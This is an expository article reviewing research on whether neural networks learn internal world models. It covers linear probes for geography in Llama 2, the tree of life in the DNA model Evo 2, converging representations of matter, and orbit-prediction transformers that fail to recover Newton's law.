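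The same test worked less well in New York, where leaving out a borough gave an error of 0.433, not much better than chance. It worked better for time. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

The regularities of word co-occurrence that Karkada and colleagues describe can explain why the coordinates of places are linearly decodable from Llama, but they don't require the places to exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. The comparison with surveyed coordinates connects Llama's map to the real world, and no such comparison is possible for Middle-earth.

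### Whether models use their maps

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that models use the information a probe finds by examining single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. In the smallest Llama 2 model, one neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. They also fixed nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison.

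The evidence for space is less direct. Switching off one neuron that responded to location hurt the model's predictions most in passages about tropical climates. Switching off another hurt them in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". The model does use these neurons, but switching off neurons that simply detected tropical or European places would have the same effect. Gurnee and Tegmark say they only conjecture that the coordinates are part of a larger model of the world.

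Later researchers have studied the shape of these representations and whether models use them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a method that searches for several smooth functions of a date instead of the date alone. It found that the release dates of songs, films and books lie along a curve in Llama 2. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested relations between objects, such as "above" and "left of". Pushing a model's activity along the direction for a relation just before it answered had the intended effect in 74.3% of cases. This is evidence that the model uses the direction to represent the relation, although a direction that merely made the word "left" more likely could have the same effect.

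*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used a linear readout to predict the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan from a trained network and, as a control, from a network with the same design but random weights. The readout reached an R² of 0.988 on the trained network. On the random network, it scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so a score of 0.5 on the trained network would have shown nothing about what it had learned. The study's evidence that the network uses its internal structure comes from a different structure, called a goal compass.

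### The tree of life in DNA

People who write about places usually know where those places are, so a language model's map may be a copy of human knowledge. DNA is different because nobody wrote it, although people do choose which genomes to sequence. Evo 2 is a model that learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. The Arc Institute, which helped develop it, says in its update *Evo 2* that the training data came from all domains of life. The model receives no diagram showing which species are related.

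Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that Evo 2 arranges bacteria much as evolutionary trees do. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, took more than 2,400 species from a public database. The database measures the evolutionary distance between two species by the total length of the branches connecting them on an evolutionary tree, which reflects the number of mutations separating 120 of their genes.

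The researchers gave Evo 2 randomly chosen stretches of 4,000 letters from each species' genome, covering about 5% of it. If they had used the same gene from every species, similar sequences would have produced similar activity whatever the model had learned. They recorded the model's activity over the second half of each stretch, so that it had at least 2,000 letters of context, and averaged the results into one point per species.

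Goodfire then linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two species along the shortest chain of links. If the species lie on a curved surface, the chain follows that surface instead of cutting through the space beside it. These distances increased roughly linearly with evolutionary distance, except for the largest ones, almost all of which involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and unusually small genomes.

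The surface also has a large flat component. Goodfire trained a linear map to find directions in which similarity matches evolutionary distance. Ten dimensions gave a correlation of 0.98 and held about 70% of the variance. When the researchers left whole branches of the tree out of the training, the correlation for those branches was about 0.9. The structure is therefore not just a result of overfitting, although the map fits the branches it was trained on better.

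A model's distances between species can correlate highly with the true distances and still give the wrong tree. Suppose species A and B are 0.10 apart, C is 0.12 from both, and D is 1 from all three. If a model swaps the A–B and A–C distances, its distances still correlate with the true ones at more than 0.999, but A's closest relative is now C instead of B. A stricter test would be to build a tree from the model's representations and compare its branches with the accepted tree.

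Evo 2 may be tracking patterns in DNA that correlate with ancestry, rather than ancestry itself. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C, and to prefer the same three-letter codes for building proteins. Goodfire could predict positions in the ten-dimensional space from how often combinations of up to four letters occur in a genome, with a correlation of about 0.9. Researchers could test whether the model places distant relatives with similar letter frequencies far apart, as it would if it represented ancestry.

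Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 identifies the species from the start of a sequence and uses this to predict the rest. Researchers could test this by moving the model's activity from one species' position to another's and checking whether the predicted letters change to match the second species. The existing results show only that evolutionary distance, or something that closely tracks it, can be decoded from the model's activity.

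A second genome model provides some evidence that the arrangement isn't unique to Evo 2. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on DNA from environmental samples and found a strong linear correspondence between its representations and Evo 2's. However, the representations would also correspond if both models had learned DNA style.

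### Molecules and materials

Models of matter learn from chemical data, and researchers can check their predictions against calculated energies. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as text strings, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The comparison also included general language models. The main measure was a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

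Models of the same kind agreed most. Text-based and three-dimensional models of small molecules agreed less, though still more than the language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. Agreement between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was nearly twice as high as in the best text-based and three-dimensional pairs for small molecules. Models with different inputs agreed partly because those inputs contain much the same information. The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the text describing which atoms are bonded nearly determines where the atoms are.

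Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model. This fits the idea that the models are converging on the structure of matter, but the training data also strongly influenced their representations. Models with different designs trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than models with the same design trained on different datasets.

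Edamadaka and colleagues then gave models trained mostly on materials a set of larger and more varied molecules. The models' energy predictions became much worse, but measures that compare whole spaces showed more agreement between the models than on familiar materials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models had collapsed onto a similar representation that left out important chemical information. For example, if every model represented only the number of atoms in a molecule, their representations would match perfectly but omit its structure.

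The estimated intrinsic dimension did not indicate this failure. It was about 5 for the simple molecules, about 10 for the largest set of familiar materials, and also about 10 for the unfamiliar molecules, on which the models did badly. Schulte and Rügamer's objections to such estimates apply here too, but even if the estimates are right, a low dimension can occur with both good and bad representations.

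A model that fails on different kinds of molecule from those it was trained on can still transfer what it has learned to a different task. Edamadaka and colleagues cite work in which representations from models trained to predict forces and energies were good enough to predict the signals of atoms in proteins under nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory technique.

### Predicting orbits without recovering gravity

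Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two masses:

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this law.

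They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on small new tasks and examined how it generalised, instead of probing it. Newton's laws describe a planet by its mass, relative position and relative velocity. The researchers created 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. A network that already organised orbits by these quantities should give similar answers for planets in similar states. The trained copies often did not, and they also often gave similar answers for planets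 in very different states.

The researchers next tested the network's predictions of force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. A symbolic regression program used the true masses and distances to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions.

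The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

This formula includes neither the distance nor the second mass, and its value varies by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, moving a planet ten times further away makes the force a hundred times weaker. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. The symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

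Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because symbolic regression on inaccurate predictions partly fits the errors in those predictions, which differ from sample to sample. The results do show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law.

The control also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass directly. The network could not have learned this mass from the orbit, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred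 from their motions, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

Large language models are trained on text about Newton's law, but that didn't help them much in a smaller test. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of those points, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor.

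### Othello and partial transfer

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares. Earlier researchers had found that a linear decoder can recover the state of the board from networks trained only on lists of moves. The networks in this study almost always chose legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes that often left the set of legal moves unchanged, so it had recovered enough of the board to do its original task.

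Vafa and colleagues trained networks on a small new task, then measured how often each gave the same answer for two games that reach the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708, so learning the game hadn't helped by this measure. It did help on larger tasks. When the task was to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one with no earlier training. A network can therefore carry over useful information about the board without organising everything it learns around the board.

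### Getting a network to represent force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure on orbits came from specific choices in the network's design, including the division of positions into 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues probed the vectors in Vafa and colleagues' trained network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In a simpler problem, they found that learning an equally good map with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data.

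They therefore used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up over a long prediction. These changes produced accurate orbits but not a precise representation of force, which depended on how many past positions the network was given.

Two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the law of gravity is fixed. Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance, and moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. If it continued in a straight line for another 0.2 units, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it ends up at (0.980, 0.199). A network given only these two positions has to calculate the pull or something equivalent, whereas one given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an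 ellipse and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with both context lengths and probed them for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Positions visible to the network | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The same kind of network can represent Newton's force or Kepler's ellipse, depending on how many past positions it is given. The ellipse is also a true description of the orbit, and the networks that used more past positions made more accurate predictions. An R² of 0.9 may mean little, since each network in the table reached it for quantities that another network represented far more precisely.

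This result does not yet fully answer Vafa and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' simulations the sun's mass never changes, so the force depends only on distance. In the original simulations the mass varied, and two positions are not enough to work out the pull of a sun whose mass is unknown. Liu and colleagues also used probes, which show that the force can be decoded, but did not test how well the network learns new tasks. They expect a network that represents force to handle unfamiliar situations better, but describe this as speculation.

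Researchers have recovered the law of gravity from a model with more physics built in. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Lemos and colleagues trained a network on orbits, with Newton's laws of motion already in its design. The network had to learn how force depends on mass and distance, but not that forces cause acceleration.

### What separates success from failure

These cases have passed different tests, so a success in one can't make up for a failure in another.

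| Structure | Decodable | Used by the model | Carries over to new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places and dates in Llama 2 | Mostly, but poorly within New York | Some evidence from single neurons | Not tested |
| Evolutionary distance in Evo 2 | Yes, or a close substitute | Not tested | Not tested |
| Energies in models of materials | Yes, for familiar materials | Yes, to predict energy | Poorly to unfamiliar molecules |
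| The board in Othello networks | Yes | At least enough for legal moves | Partly |
| Force in Vafa and colleagues' network | Not probed | No sign of it | No |
| Force in Liu and colleagues' two-position network | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

The successes differ from the failures most clearly in whether the training task required the structure. The Othello networks needed the legal moves more than the exact board, and they recovered the legal moves better. The orbit networks could predict well using an ellipse when they had a long context, but they had to work out the pull of gravity when they had only two positions. Evo 2 can predict DNA better if it recognises the species, so training encourages it to place related species close together.

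Llama's map was much worse for obscure places in New York than for well-known places around the world, and the models of materials failed on molecules unlike those in their training data. Success in these cases therefore shows that a model has learned part of the world's structure where its data were informative, but the structure it found may not hold everywhere.

Accurate prediction was a poor guide to whether a model had learned the underlying structure. The network with an R² above 0.9999 on orbits failed when tested on force, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models that made better predictions represented force less precisely. In Othello, five types of network all produced legal moves at least 99% of the time, but when trained to identify which player had more pieces, they were between 79% and 97% accurate.

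An ellipse has a simple geometry that takes only a few numbers to describe, but the networks that represented it almost perfectly represented force less well. A direct comparison would apply Vafa and colleagues' force test to both of Liu and colleagues' networks, using a sun of fixed mass. If representing the force helps with new problems, the two-position network should learn to predict the force from fewer examples, even though it is worse at predicting orbits.
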